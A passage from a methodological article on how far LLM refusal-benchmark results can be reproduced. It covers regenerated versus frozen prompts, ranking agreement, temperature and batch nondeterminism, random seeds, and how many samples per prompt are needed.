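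Another experiment kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that conducts the conversation. The researchers measured the gap between the judge's scores for an ordinary model and for a copy instructed to show a particular quirk. When the quirk was becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation, the gap was about one point with GPT-5 conducting and about six points with the other models. A refusal benchmark with fixed, single-turn prompts avoids this problem because no model improvises the user's side.

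A generated benchmark can preserve the order of the models while shifting or compressing all their scores, so *EvalBuilder* (2026) assesses ranking and calibration separately. A finding that model X refuses more than model Y may therefore hold under a new generator even if model X's measured refusal rate of 14% does not.

### What Kendall's W shows about Bloom's rankings

Gupta and colleagues also tested how well rankings held when they changed Bloom's settings, but they did not test the effect of changing the generator model. They ran the test for self-preferential bias on four Claude models, varying the number of example transcripts (zero to four), the maximum conversation length (1, 2, 5 or 10 turns) and the evaluator model's reasoning effort (four levels). Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.66 across numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths and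 0.38 across effort levels.

To calculate W for *m* rankings of *n* models, add up each model's ranks. If *S* is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

W is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when all models have equal rank totals. With *m* settings, random rankings give an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four settings, so 0.38 is weak agreement. W also converts into the average rank correlation between pairs of settings, (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The three results correspond to correlations of about 0.58, 0.51 and 0.17.

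The post describes the rankings as mostly robust to the number of examples and the conversation length. Most of that agreement could come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the least biased model in nearly every configuration. If one of four models always ranks as the least biased and the other three are ordered randomly, W still averages 0.68 over five settings and 0.70 over four, slightly more than the values Gupta and colleagues found. Their data support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 is the least biased of the four but provide very little evidence about the order of the other three.

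### How little three runs reveal about the spread

Suppose three generation runs of the 200-prompt benchmark give refusal rates of 11%, 14% and 17%. The standard deviation is 3 points, but three runs can easily vary less or more than is typical for the generator.

If the rates follow a normal distribution, the observed standard deviation *s* from *k* runs gives a confidence interval for the true standard deviation σ, because (*k* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38, so the 95% confidence interval for σ is from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.0506) = 6.3 times *s*. The table gives this interval for other numbers of runs.

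| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation | If the observed value is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.6 to 19 points |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.8 to 8.6 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.1 to 5.5 points |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.3 to 4.4 points |

Three runs are too few to distinguish a steady generator from a highly erratic one. The 3-point spread also doesn't prove that there is a shared shift, because with one response per prompt, chance variation in individual prompts and responses could alone produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.5 points.

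The standard deviation from three runs will also be less than half the true one about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% for ten runs. Around 14 of Bloom's 64 error bars should therefore be that short by chance. Averaging the variances of all 16 models for one behaviour would narrow the interval for the true standard deviation to between 0.80 and 1.3 times the pooled value, but only if the models have similar spreads, and a model that never shows the behaviour has no spread.

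Resampling the same few runs doesn't add information about the generator. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) collected ten runs of a 0–100 safety score and measured how far the average of a subset typically lay from the average of all ten. For its safe models, the gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. It concludes that scores stabilise to within about a point by the tenth run.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so a gap of 8.3 always shrinks to 0.9, whatever the scores are. If the scores are roughly normal, a gap of 8.3 for single runs implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs and a standard error of about 3.5 for the average of ten. The average of ten new runs would typically differ from the first average by about four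 points.

### A safety benchmark generated three times

The most direct evidence from 2026 on regenerated refusal tests comes from Deniz and colleagues. They generated a benchmark of harmful requests and a benchmark of harmless ones three times each, and compared the resulting model rankings. The prompts differed considerably between runs. The average cosine distance between a prompt's embedding and its nearest neighbour in another run was 0.41 for the harmful requests and 0.38 for the harmless ones. The system counts two prompts as duplicates only if their distance is below 0.05.

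The rankings were much more alike. Deniz and colleagues compared them using Kendall's τ, rescaled to (1 + τ)/2, which, ties aside, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order. It was 0.966 for the harmful requests and 0.927 for the harmless ones, so two runs ordered roughly 3% and 7% of pairs differently.

An ordinary generator would probably do worse. While this system writes prompts, three small models answer them, and if their results leave a target range, the generator is instructed to raise or lower the difficulty. This should keep the difficulty similar across runs. The system then selects prompts partly for how well they separate models. When the researchers chose the same number of harmful requests at random, agreement fell from 0.966 to 0.945. The wide gap between the models being compared also helps agreement, since the strongest and weakest were almost 48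 points apart on harmful requests.

The three runs may also not have been independent. The main text treats them as independent draws, but according to an appendix, each new run takes the earlier ones into account to avoid repeating their prompts. To measure how much a generator varies, an evaluator should start every run without access to the previous prompts.

The study provides less evidence about refusal rates than about rankings, since it reports no rates for the separate runs. The researchers also regenerated the benchmark of harmful requests with three stronger models giving the feedback on difficulty. Refusal rates moved by an average of only 0.1 points per model, though rises and falls may have cancelled out in that average. Two of the paper's tables also conflict. In one, GPT-4o has a safety rate of 68.0% and Gemma 3 27B has 85.5%, while in the other they have 42.0% and 13.5% under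 what appears to be the same judge. This conflict makes the reported rates hard to rely on and casts some doubt on the rankings too.

### Frozen or regenerated

With a frozen benchmark, two models answer the same prompts, so a difference between their refusal rates can't come from one of them getting an easier test. The same holds for an old model and its successor tested months apart. Weidener and colleagues derive each frozen prompt's identifier from its text, so nobody can edit a prompt without changing its identifier.

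The drawback of freezing the prompts is that all results depend on one arbitrary draw from the generator. If that draw happened to produce prompts with hostile wording, a model that is unusually sensitive to such wording will look worse in every later comparison. Frozen prompts can also end up in training data. A model that has learned to answer 200 published questions about padlocks and wasps' nests may still refuse the next person who asks about a jammed safe. Anthropic gives this kind of contamination as one reason for building Bloom.

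Running the generator again supports the broader claim about what it tends to produce. But if two models are tested on prompts from different runs, the difference between their scores includes the difference between the prompts. Deniz and colleagues compared their generated benchmark with an existing fixed one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 82.3% of the harmless requests in the fixed benchmark and 96.8% in the generated one, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 67% to 68% in both. Someone who tested Haiku 4.5 on the fixed benchmark and its successor on the generated one could have credited the successor with a 14-point improvement that came entirely from the prompts. Comparing models across two runs of one generator would be the same mistake, though the runs should differ less than these two benchmarks, which were built by different methods.

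Results on frozen and new prompts can disagree for reasons other than contamination. Deniz and colleagues found almost no relation between the safety ranking from the fixed benchmark and the one from their generated prompts (τ = −0.016). The fixed benchmark had averaged refusal tests with tests for harmful language in the model's output. τ rose to 0.670 with the refusal tests alone.

### Several saved runs, with every model on all of them

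An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both approaches by generating several benchmarks, saving each one, and testing every model on all of them. The invented figures below are for two models tested on three saved benchmarks, with each prompt repeated enough times to make random variation in the responses negligible.

| Saved run | Model X refuses | Model Y refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
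| 1 | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| 2 | 17% | 12% | 5 points |
| 3 | 11% | 8% | 3 points |
| Mean | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Standard deviation | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |

Run 2 is harsher for both models, so most of its effect cancels when one model's refusal rate is subtracted from the other's. If each model had been tested on separate runs of the prompt generator, with the same spreads, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would have been 3.6 points instead of 1.

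Variation between runs cancels out of the difference only to the extent that the models react alike. If model Y ignored hostile wording and refused 10% in every run, the difference would range from 1 to 7 points, with a standard deviation of 3. A single frozen benchmark would have shown only one of those differences. The evaluator should therefore calculate the difference separately for each run before averaging.

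Sharing the runs across models also saves work. Bloom's benchmarks used separate suites for each model. Self-preferential bias needs separate suites because the test has to mention the model's identity, but for the other three behaviours, nine shared sets of scenarios could have replaced 144. In Meridian Labs' newer implementation, one command writes the scenarios to a directory and another runs them against any chosen model. For a refusal benchmark, the evaluator should save the exact prompts as well as the scenarios.

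The evaluator should decide the number of runs in advance and use the same seeds, instructions, filters and generator model in all of them. The evaluator should remove near-duplicates within each run but not across runs, because removing every prompt that resembles one from an earlier run would force later runs towards stranger prompts. The evaluator should also keep any run whose refusal rate looks odd, because dropping it would remove the variation that the extra runs are meant to measure.

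Keeping one of the runs private makes it possible to check for contamination later. Suppose an older model, trained before the prompts were published, refuses 14% of the public runs and 15% of the private one, while a new model refuses 6% and 13%. The older model's results suggest that the private prompts are only slightly more likely to be refused. The new model's 7-point gap is therefore a reason to suspect that its training included the public prompts, though with only one private run, the gap could also arise because the model reacts differently to that run's wording.

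## Fixing the temperature and the other sampling settings

The probability that a model refuses a saved prompt depends on the settings used to run the model. For example, a model that refuses the shed prompt 55% of the time at temperature 1 may refuse it every time at temperature 0.

### What temperature does to a refusal

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

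*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 enlarges those differences. Suppose a response can begin with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to an answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 1. The probability of refusal is then 1/(1 + exp(−1/*T*)), which is 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula divides by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding, and the model always refuses.

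Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, so repeated responses sample the model's own distribution. At temperature 0, the model consistently refuses a prompt with a 55% chance of refusal and consistently answers one with a 45% chance. The results therefore look the same whether the underlying chance of refusal is 55% or 99%.

Temperature can also change the average refusal rate. In benchmark A, every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.1, and in benchmark B, the model always refuses the same 20 of 200 prompts. If a single token determines whether each response is a refusal, A will produce no refusals at temperature 0, while B will still produce 20.

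Real responses can begin in more than two ways, so greedy decoding can miss the more likely verdict. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model starts with "Sure" 45% of the time and answers, and starts with "I" 30% of the time or "Sorry" 25% of the time and refuses. Its refusal rate is then 55%. At temperature 0 it always answers, because "Sure" is the most probable first token. At temperature 0.5 it refuses 43% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't convert a refusal rate measured at one temperature into the rate at another without knowing the underlying token probabilities.

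### Choosing a temperature

A test of what users will experience should use the deployed product's temperature. A company whose support chatbot runs at 0.3 should test it at 0.3. If nobody has chosen a temperature, the provider's default is the natural choice, and for some models the provider advises against changing it. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, for example, strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0.

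Temperature 1 is also the right choice for estimating refusal probabilities, whatever temperature the product uses, because no other temperature samples from the model's own distribution. However, one response per prompt is weak evidence of how often the model refuses that prompt.

Temperature 0 is useful when a developer wants to isolate the effect of one change. Suppose someone edits a system prompt and compares the 200 verdicts before and after. If every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.1, about 36 verdicts will differ at temperature 1 even if the edit had no effect. At temperature 0, very few will differ by chance, so most of the differences come from the edit. But temperature 0 can also exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. In the case with two possible first tokens, an edit that raises a refusal probability from 49% to 51% changes the verdict, while one that raises it from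 55% to 95% does not.

The generator, the tested model and the judge each have their own temperature, so "we used temperature 0" is incomplete without the name of the model. At temperature 0, a generator given the same instruction in five separate calls will write nearly the same variant five times, so it needs a higher temperature. Once the prompts are saved, the generator's temperature no longer affects the repeats. The judge's temperature affects only the verdicts.

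### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the logits can still change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

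Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. The programs that do a language model's arithmetic, called kernels, don't normally add results in order of arrival, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave identical results.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Many kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes because that is faster. The shed prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at noon and at midnight. Usually the same token still has the highest logit, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the other may come out higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

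To see how often this happens, the lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

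A refusal benchmark compares verdicts rather than texts, so its results can be reproducible even when the wording varies, as it did across the eighty versions of the biography. A response that has spent its first 102 tokens declining a request is unlikely to end up answering it. The refusals that may change between runs are those where nearly tied tokens come early and lead to different decisions.

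The fix is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, they increased the time for 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running language models. Evaluators who host the model themselves can use either version, but those who use a provider's API can't control the batch.

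### How often the batch changes a verdict

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Labels changed in 0.51% of cases on safety prompts and 0.14% on capability prompts. On closer examination, only 17 of 63 candidate changes were real changes in behaviour, which puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or less than one label in a benchmark of 200 prompts. An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels.

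The study also tested directly whether batching caused the flips. Of 55 cases picked as candidates for flipping, 22 flipped under the standard software and none did with batch-invariant kernels. The drop to zero is good evidence that the batch was responsible, but because the cases were preselected, 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of the flip rate on ordinary prompts. A separate test of mixed batches found no effect on the average, though it could only have detected a shift of about 4.7 percentage points or more.

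Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found more flips. They tested open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful prompts and 100 matching benign ones, in plain text and in disguised forms such as text with lookalike Cyrillic letters. When they reran the same conditions with greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped.

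The flips largely cancelled out in the researchers' main measure, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones, which moved by between 0.01 and 0.06 over four to eight runs per model. (Another passage in the supplement gives 0.010 as the largest movement between repeats, so the wider range is safer to use.) Chance would produce roughly this much movement. If eight of 200 verdicts flip, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the difference by 0.01, the difference will typically move by about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues caution that flips need not cancel out under other conditions. If all eight flips changed the difference in the same direction, it would move by 0.08.

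They attribute the flips to changes in batch composition. That is plausible, but they ran the models with a fixed batch size of eight, so this explanation holds only if the prompts were grouped differently from run to run. Some of the flipped verdicts may also have come from their judge, which was a model behind an API.

Variation at temperature 0 can be much larger in longer tasks. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran reasoning methods 30 times per configuration and found that scores spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. Many of those methods call a model repeatedly and build on its earlier output, so a small difference has many chances to grow. It has fewer in a single response to one prompt, so the result matters more for refusal tests with long conversations or extended reasoning than for the shed prompt.

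At temperature 1, batch effects hardly matter for a refusal rate. Raising the refusing token's lead by 0.01 logits moves a 55% refusal probability to about 55.2%, a change too small to detect with any realistic number of repeats. At temperature 0, the same shift either has no effect or changes whether the model refuses. An evaluator who samples at temperature 1 and averages over many responses therefore has less reason to use batch-invariant kernels than one who relies on a single greedy response.

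### What a random seed can do

With the same random seed, probabilities and software, a model produces the same response even at temperature 1. If the batch changes the probabilities slightly, a random draw near the boundary between "Sure" and "Sorry" may select "Sorry" instead of "Sure". Batch-invariant kernels and a recorded random seed should together make a temperature-1 response repeatable on the evaluator's own hardware.

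In its documentation for a preview feature, Google Cloud describes the random seed as a "best effort" to return the same response, without guaranteeing deterministic output. Potatmitis and colleagues observe that most providers' APIs either offer no random seed or don't preserve determinism when the infrastructure changes. An evaluator who uses an API should therefore save every response, because rerunning the test may not reproduce it.

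Fixing the random seed doesn't make a refusal rate more accurate either. If random seed 42 gives 12% and random seed 43 gives 16%, publishing only the run with 42 makes the 12% repeatable but hides the variation. If an evaluator sends all five repeats of a prompt with the same random seed, and the software honours it, the five responses will be identical and the flip rate will be zero for every prompt. Each repeat needs its own random seed, recorded with the response.

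### Which models still accept a temperature

Evaluators can't choose the temperature on many commercial models released in 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before responding, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so evaluators can't set their temperature. On GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, evaluators can set it only by switching off the reasoning, which may change what the models refuse.

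Requests to Claude Fable 5.1 with a non-default temperature return an error, according to LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many providers. Some other models accept the request but ignore the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says this of Claude Opus 4.7 when users access it through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5. In July 2026, Schmalbach, a software developer, reported the same for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, citing Google's migration guide. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still sets a temperature of 0 and a random seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

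A temperature setting that is silently ignored is worse than one that causes an error, because the evaluator will report a temperature that never applied. A quick check is to ask the model for something short and open-ended, such as an invented name for a town, 20 times at temperature 0. The answers should nearly always match. If they include a dozen different names, the setting probably had no effect, although differences in hidden reasoning before the answer could also explain the variation.

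Researchers should run the same check on judge models. Zhang and colleagues report running gpt-5-mini as a judge at temperature 0. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports that the smaller gpt-5-nano returned an error because it supports only the default temperature of 1. gpt-5-mini may behave differently, but anyone who copies that judge should confirm that the temperature of 0 takes effect.

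When the temperature can't be set, repeated runs still estimate the refusal probability under the provider's settings. The accurate description is then "provider default, not adjustable", since an undocumented default may not be 1. If model X can be run at temperature 0 but model Y only at its default, testing X at 0 and Y at its default mixes a difference between models with a difference between settings. Running both at their defaults at least compares them as most customers will use them.

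### What else to hold still

Temperature 1 samples from the model's own distribution only if no other setting truncates it. Top-p truncates it by keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Suppose the model's first token can be one that starts an answer, with probability 92%, or one that starts a refusal, with probability 8%. With top-p at 0.9, only the answering token is kept, so the model never refuses. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens and can have the same effect. To measure refusal probabilities, an evaluator should set top-p to 1 and turn top-k off, where the API allows it.

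The model version should stay the same for the whole test. Providers often offer dated snapshots for this purpose, but OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, with the undated name "gpt-6-astra". A later update may not show in the name, so the evaluator should record the date of every request and finish the comparison within a short period. Mixing the order of the models and prompts also helps, because an update halfway through will then affect all of them rather than only the last ones tested.

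The system prompt must be identical, character for character, in every run, and using no system prompt also counts as a setting. Zhang and colleagues used no system prompt and applied each model's own chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message starts and ends. Every prompt also needs its own conversation, as Harish Gupta's false cascade of refusals showed.

Reasoning settings are easy to change by accident. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that a request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. Changing only the model name in such a request therefore changes the reasoning effort too. Setting the level explicitly only partly solves the problem, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. Thinking is also always on in Opus 5.5, which rules out a comparison with an older model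 whose thinking is off.

The limit on output length can create false refusals. If the model uses most of its tokens on reasoning, or the limit cuts off a long explanation before the useful part, the judge receives a response that doesn't help the user. Zhang and colleagues chose their limit of 512 tokens after looking at the longest responses in a pilot run, so that truncated answers wouldn't be scored as non-answers. An evaluator should log why each response ended and rerun the whole benchmark with a higher limit if many responses reached it. Rerunning only the truncated responses would test some prompts under different conditions from the rest.

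Finally, a refusal may not come from the tested model. Claude Opus 5.5 runs behind safety classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. When they do, the API still returns a success code and gives "refusal" as the stop reason, so a script that reads only the text may record an empty answer. Developers can also configure a fallback that sends the declined request to another model, and the benchmark would then record that model's answer as Opus 5.5's. The evaluator should switch the fallback off and save the stop reason with each response. Opus 5.5 has a biology classifier as well as a cybersecurity one, so a rise in refusals on biology prompts after a change of model could come from the filter, even if the new model itself refuses less often.

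## Sampling each prompt several times

Once the prompts are saved and the settings fixed, repeated runs of the shed prompt differ in little besides the model's random draws. Repeats therefore estimate the prompt's refusal probability, but a handful of them give only a rough estimate. If the probability is 0.3, there is a 17% chance that the model never refuses in five repeats and a 16% chance that it refuses at least three times.

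### Repeats as draws with a fixed probability

The simplest model of repeated sampling treats each response as an independent draw with the same refusal probability *p*, like tosses of a biased coin. If *k* of *n* responses are refusals, the estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.3, the standard error of the estimated refusal rate is about 20 percentage points with 5 repeats, 10 points with 20 repeats and 4.6 points with 100 repeats. Halving the error takes four times as many repeats.

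Because *p* is unknown, evaluators usually substitute *k*/*n* for it in the formula. This fails when all the responses agree. Five refusals out of five give a standard error of zero, as if the model could never answer. Resampling the responses has the same defect. Weidener and colleagues calculate an interval for each prompt by repeatedly resampling its five responses. When all five are refusals, every draw is a refusal, so the interval has zero width.

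It is more informative to ask how often the model could answer a prompt and still produce an unbroken run of refusals. If it answers with probability *q*, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 or more repeats, the limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Repeats | Standard error if *p* is 0.5 | Standard error if *p* is 0.9 | Upper 95% limit on answering, if every response was a refusal |
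|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 30 points | 95% |
| 3 | 29 points | 17 points | 63% |
| 5 | 22 points | 13 points | 45% |
| 10 | 16 points | 9 points | 26% |
| 20 | 11 points | 7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | 3% |
| 300 | 3 points | 2 points | 1% |

A claim that a model answers a particular dangerous request less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 samples, all of them refusals. One answer among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The same limits apply to refusals of harmless requests. If a model answers the shed prompt five times out of five, its refusal probability could still be as high as 45%.

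Pooling many prompts gives a much tighter limit, but only on their average. To check their benchmark, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 explicitly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and sent each one five times to all 19 models. Seven models refused all 75 times, with a reported 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%. However, each model responded to each prompt only five times. A model that always refused 14 of the prompts and answered the fifteenth 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of the same perfect score. Weidener and colleagues also acknowledge that five trials are too few to describe the rare refusals of models that almost never refuse.

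These calculations assume that the draws are independent and the probability stays fixed. Sharing a random seed between repeats breaks the first assumption, and updating the model halfway through the test breaks the second. In either case, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Larsen's measurements at four temperatures

Larsen took 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385). Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Top-p was 1 and top-k was off, so the responses at temperature 1 were sampled from the models' unmodified distributions. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave each response one of Larsen's three labels.

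Larsen revised the paper in October 2026, and its figures differ from those in the December 2025 versions. The table shows the revised flip rates, each based on five responses per prompt.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
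| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average increase happens between temperatures 0 and 0.3. An evaluator who picks 0.3 to get nearly repeatable verdicts will therefore still see much of the variation found at temperature 1. Qwen3 8B hardly changes above 0.3.

Larsen also introduces a Safety Stability Index, the share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label. A prompt with 14 refusals, four partial answers and two full answers scores 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The lowest possible score is about a third. Averaged over the four models, the index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The decline is statistically clear, but it is small because most prompts got the same label every time at both temperatures.

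The index measures only consistency, so a prompt that the model always answers scores 1, just like one that it always refuses. The main version of the index also pools all four temperatures. If a model refused a prompt in all 15 responses at the lower temperatures and answered it in all five at temperature 1, the prompt would score 0.75 and count as unstable, even though the model was consistent at each temperature. Small samples raise the score. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and answers it the other half, the prompt scores 0.69 on average with five responses and 0.59 with 20, but the score approaches 0.5 as the number of responses grows.

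Batching causes small numerical differences that probably explain some of the flips at temperature 0. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical greedy responses for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The judge also contributes, since it gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts with identical responses. If it was equally inconsistent on the other Qwen prompts, it would account for about 51 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0. The same calculation for Llama gives about one flip out of 45.

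The type of request matters at least as much as the temperature. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark without copyright requests could have a much lower flip rate. Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently from the small ones he tested.

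### Whether three responses are enough

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt. To support this, he drew random subsets of the Llama 3.1 8B responses to each prompt and checked whether each subset's majority label matched that of the full set. At temperature 1, one response matched the five-response majority 90.3% of the time, and three matched it 94.8% of the time. With all temperatures pooled and 20 responses as the reference, one response matched 92.5% of the time, three 95.1%, five 96.3% and ten 97.8%. In the abstract of the revised paper, Larsen advises taking more samples at higher temperatures instead of using a single threshold, but in the conclusion he still recommends at least three.

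These percentages overstate how often a new test would give the same verdict, because the sampled responses also count toward the reference majority. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, one response matches the majority of its own set of five 69% of the time. The majority of three responses from that set matches it 81% of the time, and the majority of all five always does. The majority of five new responses would match the old majority only 50% of the time.

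The figure for a single response also adds nothing to the Safety Stability Index. The chance that a response drawn at random carries the majority label is that label's share of the set, which is how Larsen defines the index. So 90.3% is simply the average index for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1. (The 0.926 he reports elsewhere for the same responses comes from a different judge.)

Larsen collected five responses per prompt, so using all five gives 100% agreement with the full set by construction. He notes this but still concludes that more than 97% agreement at temperatures 0.7 and 1 requires all five. If he had collected 20 responses at temperature 1, a subset of five would almost certainly have had less than 100% agreement with the full set, and the same reasoning could have led him to require more than five.

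A majority label also discards the probability. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.55 and one with 0.99 will usually both count as refused. Extra repeats can also make a refusal rate calculated from majority labels less accurate. In benchmark A, where every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.1, the average of the individual verdicts is about 10% for any number of repeats, but the rate from majority labels is 2.8% with three responses per prompt and 0.9% with five. The refusal rate should therefore be the average of the individual verdicts.

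Agreement on individual prompts also doesn't measure the error in the average refusal rate. If 5% of the prompts get the wrong majority label, the refusal rate can be off by less than five points, because prompts wrongly labeled as refusals partly offset those wrongly labeled as answers.

For greedy decoding, Larsen's abstract recommends one response per prompt, since a single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time. Greedy responses therefore usually agree with one another, but repeating them doesn't show whether sampling would give the same refusal rate. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares the two methods for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B on three sets of prompts that a model should refuse. In all six comparisons, the refusal rate was 1.1 to 4.4 points lower with ordinary sampling than with greedy decoding.

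The right number of repeats depends on the claim. A single response to every prompt already gives an unbiased estimate of the average refusal rate on a frozen benchmark, and repeats make it more precise. Three responses per prompt are too few to list the prompts that a model usually refuses, because a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.7 will be answered at least twice in 22% of such sets. Three responses also cannot show that a model practically never answers a dangerous request, since a model that answers it 63% of the time will still refuse all three times in about 5% of sets.

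Rare answers matter because users can try again. If a model answers a request 5% of the time, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Larsen calculates how many attempts an attacker would need, using the 454 combinations of model and prompt (out of 3,504) that produced any full compliance in 20 responses. The median is two attempts, and 69% of the combinations need no more than five. He describes this as a vulnerability created by unstable refusals. But a median of two means that the models complied at least half the time in about half of these combinations, and they may always comply in some of them. His figures are therefore of little use for prompts that a model nearly always refuses, for which 20 responses are too few.

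### Why a flip rate needs the number of repeats

With two possible verdicts, the chance that a set of *n* responses contains both is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.95 produces both refusals and non-refusals in 23% of sets of five samples and in 64% of sets of 20, although the model behaves the same way in both tests.

| Refusal probability | 2 repeats | 5 repeats | 20 repeats | 100 repeats |
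|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 83% | 99.9% | 100% |

With enough repeats, every prompt flips between refusal and compliance unless its refusal probability is exactly 0 or 1. So a model with a flip rate of 60% over 100 repeats could be more consistent than one with a flip rate of 30% over five.

This affects how we read Larsen's headline result that between 18% and 28% of prompts flip, which uses 20 responses spread over four temperatures. The single-temperature rates use five. For Gemma 3 12B, the pooled rate is 18.4% and the highest rate at any one temperature is 12.6%. The larger number of responses would produce some of that difference even if temperature had no effect.

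The simplest way to compare two models is to use the same number of repeats for both. If one test used 20 responses per prompt and the other used five, the evaluator can calculate how often each prompt in the longer test would have flipped in a random set of five of its responses. For example, a prompt with 19 refusals and one answer flips only in sets that include the answer, which are 25% of the total.

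Another option is to report the share of response pairs that disagree. For a prompt with *k* refusals in *n* responses, it is

2*k*(*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

Its expected value is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for any number of repeats above one. For the prompt with a refusal probability of 0.95, that is 9.5% with either five or 20 repeats. More repeats only make the estimate more precise.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

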